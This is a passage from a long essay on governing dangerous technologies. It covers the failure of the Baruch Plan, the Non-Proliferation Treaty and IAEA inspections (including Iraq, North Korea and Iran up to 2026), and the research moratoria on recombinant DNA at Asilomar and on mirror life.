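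Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the veto hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond, even by war, whatever the Council decided. This seems right, so Baruch's clause added little security. But it made the plan harder for the Soviet Union to accept, since the United States and its friends dominated the Council and the veto was the Soviet Union's main protection there.

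Baruch's second change fixed the order of events. The consultants had left open when the United States would stop making bombs. Baruch said it would stop, and dispose of those it had, only after the system of control was working and the punishments were in place. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". An early step was a survey of uranium deposits, including Soviet ones, and the United States could see the results, then withdraw and keep its bombs. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, complained to Truman in July that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining cards were American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, and that the plan required it to give up both at once.

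Baruch probably gets too much of the blame for this. Barnard and colleagues had also wanted to begin with raw materials and deal with the bombs late. They left the schedule to negotiators because it would affect whether nations accepted the system but not whether the system worked. That is true, but getting nations to accept the system was the harder half of the problem.

### The Soviet counterproposal and the vote

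Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would first agree to ban atomic weapons, then destroy all existing ones within three months and pass laws against violations within six, according to the press report *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*. The veto would stay. At the end of July, he told a committee that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reported. Since only the United States had bombs to destroy, it would have had to disarm without a reliable way to tell whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

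The Soviet position softened a little in the autumn. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway for the Wilson Center, cites cables from Stalin's files showing that in November Stalin approved a call for permanent international control, with special inspection bodies. Gromyko also accepted that inspectors could decide daily matters by majority vote.

On 30 December 1946 the Commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The disagreement went beyond the veto over punishments, which Kihss (1946), who covered the meeting for the New York Herald Tribune, called the only major point of difference. At the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947), in February, Gromyko still insisted that a ban on the bomb should not wait for a full system of control, and he accused the United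 States of trying to secure a monopoly. The plan needed the Council's approval, which the Soviet Union could veto, and it never came into force.

### Would the Authority have had too much power?

The consultants worried about this themselves. They wanted the Authority to do only what security required, to recruit staff from many countries, and to answer to a UN body, perhaps the Security Council, much as American agencies answer to committees of Congress. The Authority would probably also have been too weak physically to become a world dictator. It could not have defended its own plants against the countries they stood in, whereas Bostrom's global institution might keep a nuclear arsenal to enforce its rules.

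A more realistic danger was that one side would control the international authority. Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, wrote in 1946 that any controlling organisation would be "in reality, probably… American". Removing the veto would have made this worse, because a majority friendly to the United States could then have authorised punishment of the Soviet Union over its objection.

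The Authority's expertise was another problem, because its overseers would have depended on it for the facts they needed to judge it. It was supposed to know more about atomic energy than any government, so that it could recognise new dangers and redraw the line between safe and dangerous work. The failure of denaturing would also have enlarged its role. Even on optimistic assumptions, the consultants expected about half of all atomic power to come from the Authority's own plants. If the supposedly safe power stations were dangerous, the Authority would have had to run or closely supervise most of the other half.

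Spreading the plants around the world was meant to protect each country against the others and to keep the Authority from becoming too strong. It would also have made the Authority's collapse more dangerous, because many governments would have been left with a bomb factory.

### Why there was no agreement

Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. They think better-informed policymaking would probably not have changed the outcome. But some of the causes they discuss are more convincing than others.

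Distrust was growing, and the wartime allies were quarrelling over Poland, Romania, Germany and Iran. This helps explain why a deal was difficult, but it is a weaker explanation for why one was impossible, because rivals who distrust each other sometimes agree, as the superpowers later did on missiles.

Espionage added to the distrust, though historians disagree about how much it affected American policy. It may also have made the American plans less attractive to the Soviet Union. The plans offered scientific and technical knowledge in stages, as part of the benefit of cooperating, but Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team on the Manhattan Project, and other spies had already given the Soviet Union some of that knowledge. The Soviet Union also learned from the official American account of the project, published in August 1945, and its secret police printed 30,000 copies in Russian.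 The main thing the United States still had to offer was its own disarmament, which the plans left until last.

American leaders were also reluctant to give up the bomb. OSTI's *International Control*, a US Department of Energy history, says they would not surrender the deterrent without adequate controls because their army was demobilising while Soviet troops remained in Europe. Many saw no hurry. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, believed the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and the means to exploit poor ore quickly. While its diplomats proposed international ownership of uranium, the United States was secretly trying to corner the world's high-grade deposits. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the administration was negotiating only for propaganda.

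The strongest evidence that agreement was never possible concerns Stalin. He launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech, so Baruch's terms cannot have caused it. He also opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. He followed the talks closely, but Holloway cautions that this doesn't mean he thought an agreement possible or desirable. Gromyko said some forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up creating his own bomb. He added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". If Gromyko was right on both points, each leader had reason to refuse if he expected the other to, so Stalin's determination and American reluctance were not really separate causes of the failure.

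### Was there ever a window?

Some writers think a better offer could have worked. The historian James Chace argues in *Sharing the Atom Bomb* (1996) that the superpowers might well have reached agreement if Truman had followed the approach of Acheson and Henry Stimson. *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, written in September 1945, urged Truman to approach Moscow early, without waiting for the Soviet system to become more liberal. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had suggested telling the Soviet Union about the project even earlier, in 1944, before the United States had a bomb to give up.

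Nobody can rule these chances out, because the United States never tested them. But any plan that included a reliable uranium survey would have met the same obstacle. The consultants wanted a permanent right to re-survey any region, and Stalin would have seen foreign geologists as scouts for American bombers. Less access would hardly have reassured the Americans. They watched the Soviet programme from outside for four years, and the 1949 test still surprised most of their intelligence officers and military planners. In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, the United States needed more inspection than the Soviet Union could safely allow.

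The 2026 essay *You Need to Know About the Baruch Plan* argues that the window for creating a central authority closed with the first Soviet atomic test in 1949. I would put the closing earlier, because from August 1945 the window was probably open only in a technical sense. Controlling the uranium supply was a workable way to limit bomb-making, and the world still had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947, but neither the United States nor the Soviet Union was willing to go first.

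### Why a monopoly gives rivals a reason to refuse

A monopoly makes control easier because there is only one arsenal to dismantle and one set of plants to take over. But it also makes the order of steps very hard to agree on. A simple calculation, meant as an illustration and not taken from the historians, shows why.

Suppose the rival must open its territory and stop its own programme before the leader disarms. Let D be what the outcome is worth to the rival if the leader then disarms, E what it is worth if the leader keeps its weapons, and B what the rival can expect from refusing and building its own. If p is the probability that the leader keeps its promise, the rival should accept only when pD + (1 − p)E is at least B, or

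p ≥ (B − E) / (D − E).

If D is 10, B is 6 and E is 0, all invented values, the rival must believe there is at least a 60 per cent chance that the leader will disarm. Stalin's estimate was presumably far lower. The sequence Gromyko proposed would have reversed the problem, because the United States would have had to guess whether the Soviet Union would stop after the American bombs were gone.

Negotiators often deal with this by dividing a bargain into small steps, so that neither side risks much at once. But a monopoly is difficult to give up in small steps. If the United States had scrapped half its bombs in 1946, it would still have been the only country with any.

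A rival that already has the weapon risks less by cooperating. If having its own bombs raises E from 0 to 4, the required probability falls to about 33 per cent. Zaidi and Dafoe likewise list military parity among the few changes that might have made a bargain possible, and near-parity helped produce the missile agreements of 1972. But waiting for parity also meant letting arsenals grow. By the end of 1949 there were two nuclear powers and more than 100 bombs, and ten years later there were more than 10,000 bombs.

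## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and nuclear inspections

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. It opened for signature in 1968, came into force in 1970 and has 191 members. Nearly all of them have promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, and they let international inspectors check that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The treaty left reactors and fuel plants in national hands. The failed 1946 plan had rejected that arrangement on the grounds that it would breed suspicion and cheating. Some members did cheat, and one left and tested a bomb. But far fewer countries have nuclear weapons today than American leaders feared in the 1960s.

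### What each side promised

The treaty has two classes of member. The nuclear-weapon states are the five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. They promised not to hand over nuclear weapons or help other countries make them. Every other member promised not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and to accept inspections.

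In return, the non-nuclear members gained a right to civilian nuclear technology and, in Article VI, a commitment by all members to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. In practice, this commitment applies mainly to the five nuclear-weapon states. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty.

The inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an organisation linked to the United Nations, and their system of checks is called "safeguards". How much they may see depends on the country. Treaty members without nuclear weapons must put all nuclear material in their peaceful activities under safeguards. Nuclear Engineering International reports that India, Israel and Pakistan accept checks only on particular items, and the five nuclear-weapon states accept them only on selected facilities, under "voluntary offer agreements".

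### Why bomb material is a chokepoint

Every nuclear bomb needs fissile material, which in practice means plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces, and natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that a uranium bomb needs. Enrichment raises that share. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* calls it the main barrier to making uranium for weapons, because it requires separating nearly identical isotopes.

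The basic principles of bomb design have been public for decades, and no treaty can undo that. But a government can't build a bomb without fissile material, however good its physicists are. Fissile material is also unusually well suited to inspection, because inspectors can weigh, sample and seal it, and nobody can copy it the way they can copy a blueprint. Some governments now hope that advanced computer chips can serve as a similar chokepoint for AI.

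The treaty controls this chokepoint less tightly than the 1946 plan would have. That plan began with international ownership of uranium mines. Ordinary safeguards don't apply to mining or ore processing, and the full procedures begin only when uranium is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich. A state may also withdraw material from safeguards for a military use the treaty allows, such as a submarine reactor, after making an arrangement with the agency.

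### How inspectors keep count

A state first declares its nuclear facilities, their layout and the material in them. Inspectors compare the declared layout with the building and choose where to take measurements. The operator then records all nuclear material that enters, leaves or gets lost in processing, and the state sends the agency regular reports.

Inspectors visit to compare the records with the material. They count fuel assemblies, take samples, and rely on seals and cameras to cover the time between visits. They have to allow for tricks by the state, such as falsifying its records, installing dummy fuel, or borrowing material from another plant for the length of an inspection.

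Inspectors cannot account for every gram of nuclear material, so the IAEA plans its work around the "significant quantity", which it defines as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded".

| Material | Significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium (20 per cent uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
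| Uranium below 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium) |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes |

Suppose a plant begins the year with 200 kilograms of plutonium, receives 900 and ships out 880. Its books should show 220. If inspectors measure 217, the plant has 3 kilograms of "material unaccounted for", well below the 8 kilograms that count as a "significant quantity". But if the plant can measure the plutonium passing through it only to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is about 9 kilograms, which is more than a significant quantity. At a large plant, inspectors can't distinguish a theft from a measurement error by accounting alone, so they also need the seals and cameras.

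The agency estimates that a state with everything else ready could turn plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal into bomb components in seven to ten days. Starting from spent reactor fuel would take one to three months, and starting from low-enriched uranium would take three to twelve months. Inspectors therefore need to check most often the material that could be converted fastest.

The thresholds depend partly on money. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the agency's figure. If the agency adopted the lower number, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it is already short of funds. He argues that the system has a gap if someone could divert enough material for a weapon without crossing the present threshold. Governments had to decide how much doubt about compliance they would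 accept, as they did in the 1963 test-ban talks.

When a country's figures don't add up, the agency asks for an explanation. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the matter goes to the agency's Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states. The Board can find the country in non-compliance and report it to the UN Security Council, which can order sanctions or authorise force. The agency itself has almost no power to punish. The five nuclear-weapon states are also the five Security Council members with a veto. Baruch had wanted to remove the veto over punishment, and because it remains, a country that cheats may escape punishment if one of the five protects it.

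### Why governments let the inspectors in

Because civilian and military nuclear work look alike, the treaty needed inspectors. A senior American official explained in 1967 that outsiders could often find a nuclear facility but usually couldn't tell what went on inside it without an inspection.

Vaynman and Volpe argue that states are willing to admit inspectors because nuclear technology is not closely integrated with the rest of a country's forces, so inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about them.

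Their best evidence comes from West Germany, which had a large civilian nuclear industry and helped negotiate the inspection rules. In 1967 its officials told the Americans they were worried that the Soviet Union would place its own people among the inspectors "to carry out industrial espionage". They feared losing commercial secrets about reactors and mentioned no danger to West Germany's armed forces. They also thought Soviet leaders would have less reason to attack West Germany if inspections could confirm that it was not secretly building a bomb.

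This is good evidence about West Germany, which had American troops on its soil and an alliance to protect it. It may not apply to a state whose enemies are considering an attack on its nuclear plants. Inspectors have to know where the plants are and how they are laid out, and for that state these details are military secrets.

### Iraq, the Khan network and North Korea

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a treaty member, had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work had taken place at a research centre the agency regularly visited. Inspectors had checked whether Iraq's declarations were correct, but not whether they were complete.

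The agency responded with a reform programme that led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that adopts the protocol must report much more, including its uranium mines, and admit inspectors to places beyond its declared nuclear plants. The agency can conclude that *all* of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use only if the state has both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and the protocol in force. But the protocol is voluntary, so the states that most need inspecting can decline it.

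The next failure involved trade in enrichment technology. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who had taken enrichment designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan in the 1970s, later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea through a network of workshops and middlemen in several countries. The treaty did little to stop him, because Pakistan had never joined and safeguards applied to nuclear material rather than machine parts.

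The network collapsed after American and European authorities seized a shipment of parts bound for Libya in 2003. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December, and Khan confessed on television two months later. In 2004 the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to have laws against helping private groups obtain such weapons and to control exports of the relevant goods. After years of buying equipment, Libya was still far from a bomb, so the fissile material chokepoint still worked in that case even though the trade in machinery evaded the rules.

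North Korea is a different kind of failure, because inspectors detected the problem early but the country still built a bomb. It joined the treaty in 1985 and admitted inspectors in 1992. Their samples soon suggested that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. It refused a closer inspection, and the IAEA's Board reported it to the Security Council in 1993. North Korea threatened to leave the treaty, then froze its programme under a 1994 deal with the United States. When that deal broke down, it expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

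Article X of the treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. A country can therefore build up nuclear skills and plants as a member and then withdraw. The Additional Protocol would not have solved this problem, and governments have never removed the option.

### Iran after the strikes

Iran's hidden enrichment work became public in 2002, and the Board referred the country to the Security Council in 2006. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its programme and closer inspection in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States abandoned that agreement in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium far beyond the limits. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and inspectors lost access to the workshops that make its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

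On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance over undeclared material and activities. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The agency planned to inspect the plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). The United States joined the attack on 22 June, and by the end of the month the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors.

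Before the bombing, inspectors had a good idea of how much enriched uranium Iran had. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report to the Board, estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, of which the agency had verified 432.9 kilograms. At 60 per cent, the full stock contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

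Inspectors regained some access at first. Iran and the agency agreed on new procedures in Cairo in September 2025. In IAEA (2025), the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Board that inspectors had visited many of the undamaged sites by November. On 20 November the Board asked for information on Iran's uranium stockpile, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, two days after Grossi attended indirect talks between Washington and Tehran.

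Inspectors returned to the undamaged Bushehr power plant in June. It was the only place they inspected in the quarter before the Board's November meeting, according to *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (EconoTimes, 2026). *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that at the meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". The bombed sites were still closed, and the agency did not know where the Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

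Iran argues that the attacks made normal inspections impossible. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, said that blaming Iran for the disruption confuses cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. This doesn't fully excuse Iran, which was restricting inspectors years before the attacks. But the attacks gave Iran concrete grounds to fear that inspections could give away targets. The trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe, which was mild for West Germany, is severe for Iran.

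The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants. They also ended the accounting that other countries had relied on to know how much uranium Iran had. Its stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent probably survived the attacks of June 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Shafaq News, relaying Reuters, reported in June 2026 that three months of war had brought no major change in the agency's overall assessment. Iran has less equipment for making a bomb than it did in early 2025, but nobody outside the country can say how close it is to having one.

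### Nine nuclear powers instead of twenty

In March 1963 President Kennedy told reporters he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970, instead of four, and fifteen or twenty by 1975. More than sixty years later there are nine: the five that the treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states, plus India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before it joined the treaty in 1991. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory.

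The gap between forecast and outcome is weaker evidence that the treaty worked than it looks. Kennedy was describing what might happen if efforts to prevent proliferation failed, and he was trying to win support for a test ban. Such forecasts also tended to count the countries that could build a bomb, and many of those turned out not to want one.

Even so, every country that has tested its first bomb since 1970 was outside the treaty at the time. This may be because governments that didn't want the bomb were the most willing to sign. *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (Fuhrmann and Lupu, 2016) tries to account for this by estimating how favourable each state already was to such commitments, and still finds that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. But nobody can directly observe what governments wanted beforehand, so the finding depends on how well the study estimated it.

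Alliances clearly mattered. West Germany and Japan could rely on American nuclear weapons instead of building their own. When the United States found in the 1970s that South Korea and Taiwan were working towards a bomb, it was able to press both to stop because they depended on its protection. But Britain and France had the same ally and built their own weapons anyway.

Cost explains less about why most states have no bomb. Libya failed to build one because of the expense and difficulty, but Pakistan and North Korea succeeded despite being poor. Cost probably deters governments with only a mild interest in the bomb, but does little to stop one that believes its survival is at stake.

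The evidence on military coercion is mixed. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded by putting far more money and staff into its secret nuclear programme. The 1991 war and the inspections that followed ended that programme, but this depended on Iraq being defeated and having to admit inspectors. The attacks on Iran have so far reduced its nuclear capacity, but they have also made outsiders less certain about the state of its programme.

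These explanations are more compatible than they seem. When the United States pressured South Korea, it could demand that the country ratify the treaty and accept inspections, which was easier for South Korea to agree to than an open-ended promise to its patron. Inspectors also supplied the evidence governments needed before they would impose sanctions on North Korea or Iran. The treaty probably achieved a good deal by making pressure from powerful states more precise and easier to justify, but much less where no powerful state was willing or able to apply pressure.

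### Rules for some

That dependence on powerful states is also the main complaint against the treaty. Five countries may keep the weapons that everyone else must renounce. They can veto punishment for themselves and their friends, and they choose which of their facilities inspectors see. India, which refused to join, has called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid". The promise not to acquire weapons is also easier to check than the treaty's other main promise, to negotiate disarmament, because inspectors can discover that 8 kilograms of plutonium are missing but can't measure whether a government is negotiating in good faith.

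Non-nuclear members had some leverage at first, because the treaty was due to expire after 25 years unless they renewed it. In 1995 they agreed to extend it indefinitely. Since then their main forum has been a review conference held roughly every five years, which adopts its final document only if every member agrees.

The 2026 review conference in New York ended on 22 May without an agreed document, as the previous two had. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the text no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, concluded that there was no consensus and never put the document forward for adoption.

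Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, sees a deadlock over one regional issue, like those of 2015 and 2022, and argues that these conferences should not focus on such issues. But even with a deal on Iran, the document would have been weak. Flatoff and Kimball describe the five nuclear-weapon states, who agreed on little else, working together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the final version no longer mentioned a successor to New START or pledges not to use nuclear weapons first. It also no longer included the principle that the treaty's indefinite extension does not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely.

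The Non-Proliferation Treaty remains in force, and its next review conference is due in 2031. Many non-nuclear states have put their hopes in the separate 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for everyone, though no nuclear-armed state has joined it. *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reports that the ban treaty's members ended their first review conference with a joint declaration in December 2026.

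Defenders of the NPT reply that it did not create the inequality, since the five had their bombs before anyone signed. They argue that without the treaty more states would probably have nuclear weapons, and that the countries most at risk would be those with a newly armed neighbour. They can also point out that the world's nuclear arsenals have fallen by more than 80 per cent since their 1986 peak, to roughly 12,000 warheads, although the end of the Cold War and agreements between Washington and Moscow explain most of that decline.

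This is a good argument for staying in the treaty, and most governments seem to accept it, but it is a less convincing answer to the complaint about accountability. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned after the 2026 conference that the five nuclear-weapon states are wrong to assume that other countries will keep their promises if the five neglect their own. So far that assumption has worked well for them. No country has left the treaty over slow disarmament, because by leaving it would weaken the rule that keeps its neighbours from getting nuclear weapons.

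## Research moratoria on recombinant DNA and mirror life

Governments began to negotiate over nuclear weapons only after the first bombs had exploded. Biologists have twice tried to set limits earlier. In 1974, researchers who had just learned to move genes between species asked their colleagues to postpone some of the experiments this made possible, and the pause lasted until a meeting the following February. In 2024, 38 scientists argued that nobody should ever create "mirror life", a hypothetical kind of organism that nobody yet knows how to build. Supporters of the proposal disagree about how much research it should stop.

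### Moving genes between species

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different sources. Many bacteria carry small rings of DNA, called plasmids, alongside their main chromosome. In the early 1970s biochemists learned to cut a plasmid open, insert a gene from another species, and return the ring to a bacterium, which then copies the foreign gene whenever it divides. This let researchers make as many copies of a single animal gene as they needed for their studies. Companies later used the method to make human insulin in vats of bacteria.

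Early worries centred on work by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford. Berg had joined DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours in rodents, to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. An obvious next step was to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the altered bacteria escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, a history of the European side of the debate, describes a 1971 summer school in Sicily where about eighty people argued about the hazards until midnight.

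In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by Berg, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer experiments that gave bacteria antibiotic resistance they did not already have or linked DNA from animal viruses to plasmids. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts that the letter was milder about adding ordinary animal DNA to plasmids, which it said nobody should do "lightly". The scientists who signed and deferred their work included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the plasmid method and were best placed to continue.

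### Matching containment to risk

About 150 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide whether the pause should end. Most were molecular biologists, but a few were lawyers and journalists. They had almost no data on the dangers. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) sets out the two principles they agreed on: scientists should plan containment as part of every experiment, and the strength of that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible.

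| Estimated risk | Typical experiment | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that don't normally exchange genes | Restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses or mammals into bacteria | Gloves, negative air pressure, bacteria that grow poorly outside the lab |
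| High | Work that might cause severe disease or ecological damage | Air locks, showers, treated exhaust air, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

The most original idea was biological containment, which meant using bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory and plasmids that could not spread to other bacteria. The participants thought this could make the work safer by many orders of magnitude, but they insisted that researchers test the weakened bacteria before relying on them. They also temporarily ruled out some experiments, including those with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or with toxin genes.

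They admitted that their first estimates of risk would be partly intuition, so they wanted standards to be strictest at the start, when later evidence could still justify loosening them.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines on this model in June 1976. Institutions had to follow them to receive NIH funding. In 1977 a meeting of infectious disease specialists concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was too weak to cause an epidemic, even with foreign genes added. NIH scientists then put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and found that the DNA in this form infected mice far less readily than the virus itself did. NIH began to relax the guidelines in late 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary precautions.

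### Why the pause held

No violation of the 1974 pause is known. Only a few laboratories had the necessary skills, and their leaders knew one another. Nearly all of these laboratories depended on public money. No company depended on the method yet. Boyer co-founded Genentech, the first big firm to use it, in 1976. Complying with the letter would also delay a scientist's work by only a few months, and rivals would face the same delay.

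Competition soon strained the rules further. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene, used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. The team later destroyed the results and repeated the work. The guidelines never bound companies that funded their own research, although many said they would comply.

At a 2025 workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the law professor Alta Charo pointed out that when the US government funds less of the research, it loses an important means of controlling it, partly because the constitution limits its other ways of regulating science. She also warned against pauses with no defined end. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit on human gene editing advised against making heritable changes until there was a "societal consensus", but never specified what would count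 as one. Charo regards this as a veiled call for prohibition. In their 1974 letter on recombinant DNA, scientists avoided this problem by calling for a scientific meeting to decide how to proceed.

### A meeting of insiders

Critics of Asilomar complained that the organisers reduced a large subject to laboratory safety. *A Controversy On Tape*, a history of the American debate, lists questions then open, such as whether it was ethical to move genes across species and whether the technique would lead to the genetic engineering of people. The conference answered neither question, and it left biological weapons off the agenda.

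Berg later replied that participants had only a few days to decide whether and how the work could resume, and that the other questions could wait until they were closer and easier to assess. This is a fair defence of leaving out human gene therapy, since the first approved trial was fifteen years away. It is a weaker defence of leaving out weapons, because the treaty banning biological weapons came into force a month after the conference and the Soviet Union was already violating it.

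Another complaint was that the scientists who wanted to do the experiments had written the rules for them. *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995), written by two of the organisers, credits the conference with beginning "an exceptional era" in the public discussion of science policy. That is true, but outsiders forced much of the discussion. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the planned research at Harvard and MIT and appointed a panel of residents, none of whom worked in the field. After months of hearings, the panel let the research proceed under the NIH guidelines with a few extra safeguards.

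The Cambridge panel showed that lay people could master the subject, so the organisers had little reason to leave them out. But it also suggests that a more representative meeting might have reached much the same rules. Members of Congress introduced several bills to regulate the research, but none passed. According to Distillations, a history of science magazine, a television interviewer asked Berg in March 1977 whether he regretted speaking out. Berg said it had been right at the time, but he did not know what he would do if he had to choose again.

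### Organisms in mirror image

Many molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed components and its DNA from right-handed ones. Chemists can already make mirror-image proteins and DNA, which drug developers like because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror organism would consist entirely of reversed molecules. It could not evolve from existing life, and nobody has made one. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026), published by the RAND Corporation, estimates that scientists might be able to make one in ten to thirty years.

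For years mirror life attracted more enthusiasm than concern. The geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis imagined that it would not interact with other organisms, so researchers could experiment with it safely, according to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, a paper on how to govern such research. In 2019 a group of biologists met to suggest projects for the US National Science Foundation and chose mirror bacteria as a leading candidate. "Everybody thought this was cool," John Glass, a synthetic biologist who attended, told MIT Technology Review for *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (2026).

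In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (*Science*, 2024), Adamala, Agashe and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the same property. Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, as do many of the viruses and predators that keep bacteria in check, so mirror bacteria might evade many of these defences at once. If they escaped and found enough food, they might spread through ecosystems and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. The researchers don't predict this outcome, but they say they cannot rule it out. Most of them were sceptical of the danger at first, and some had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves.

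They also reject the solution that worked in 1975, matching containment to risk, because a single failure could be global and irreversible. A laboratory could make mirror bacteria dependent on a nutrient that doesn't occur in nature, but accidents could still happen, and somebody else could remove the safeguard later. Medicines might protect some patients, but no one could treat whole ecosystems.

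Adamala and colleagues recommend against creating mirror organisms unless compelling evidence shows they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They want funders to refuse such projects and governments to consider controls on a few of the components a mirror cell would need. They propose no new limits on most work with mirror molecules, which has medical uses and doesn't require a living mirror cell.

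### Can anyone know the risk in advance?

Some scientists think the warning is overstated. AAI (2025), the news service of the American Association of Immunologists, reported that one immunologist, Dr Perrin, thought the analysis paid too little attention to how the immune system might respond and to the many drugs that might help. Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, accept that some existing antibiotics should work. But they add that antibiotics normally rely on the patient's immune system to finish clearing an infection, and that against mirror bacteria every patient might resemble someone with a severe immune deficiency. Sweere works for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit organisation that grew out of the *Science* paper, so the article represents one side of the debate. Several speakers at the National Academies workshop, which the fund had requested, thought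 important evidence was still missing.

A British government meeting in January 2025 concluded that many of the risks of mirror life will not be understood unless it "comes into being" (quoted in MacKenzie, Black and Pal, 2026, *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards*). This is close to the Collingridge dilemma. Cooper and Sweere are more optimistic about predicting the risks. Chemists have made mirror molecules for decades, and researchers can test how immune systems respond to them without building a mirror cell. Such tests can't establish how a whole organism would behave in the wild, but they could show whether the main assumption behind the warning is wrong.

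The history also suggests that the dilemma depends partly on who is looking for risks. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, dates the first scientific warning to 1992, 27 years before the 2019 meeting. In *A Firebreak for Mirror Life* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2025), a University of Minnesota biologist who had worked on mirror cells describes focusing on one part of the problem, with no training in ecology or medicine. The biologist changed course after others presented the evidence, and credits luck for this happening in time.

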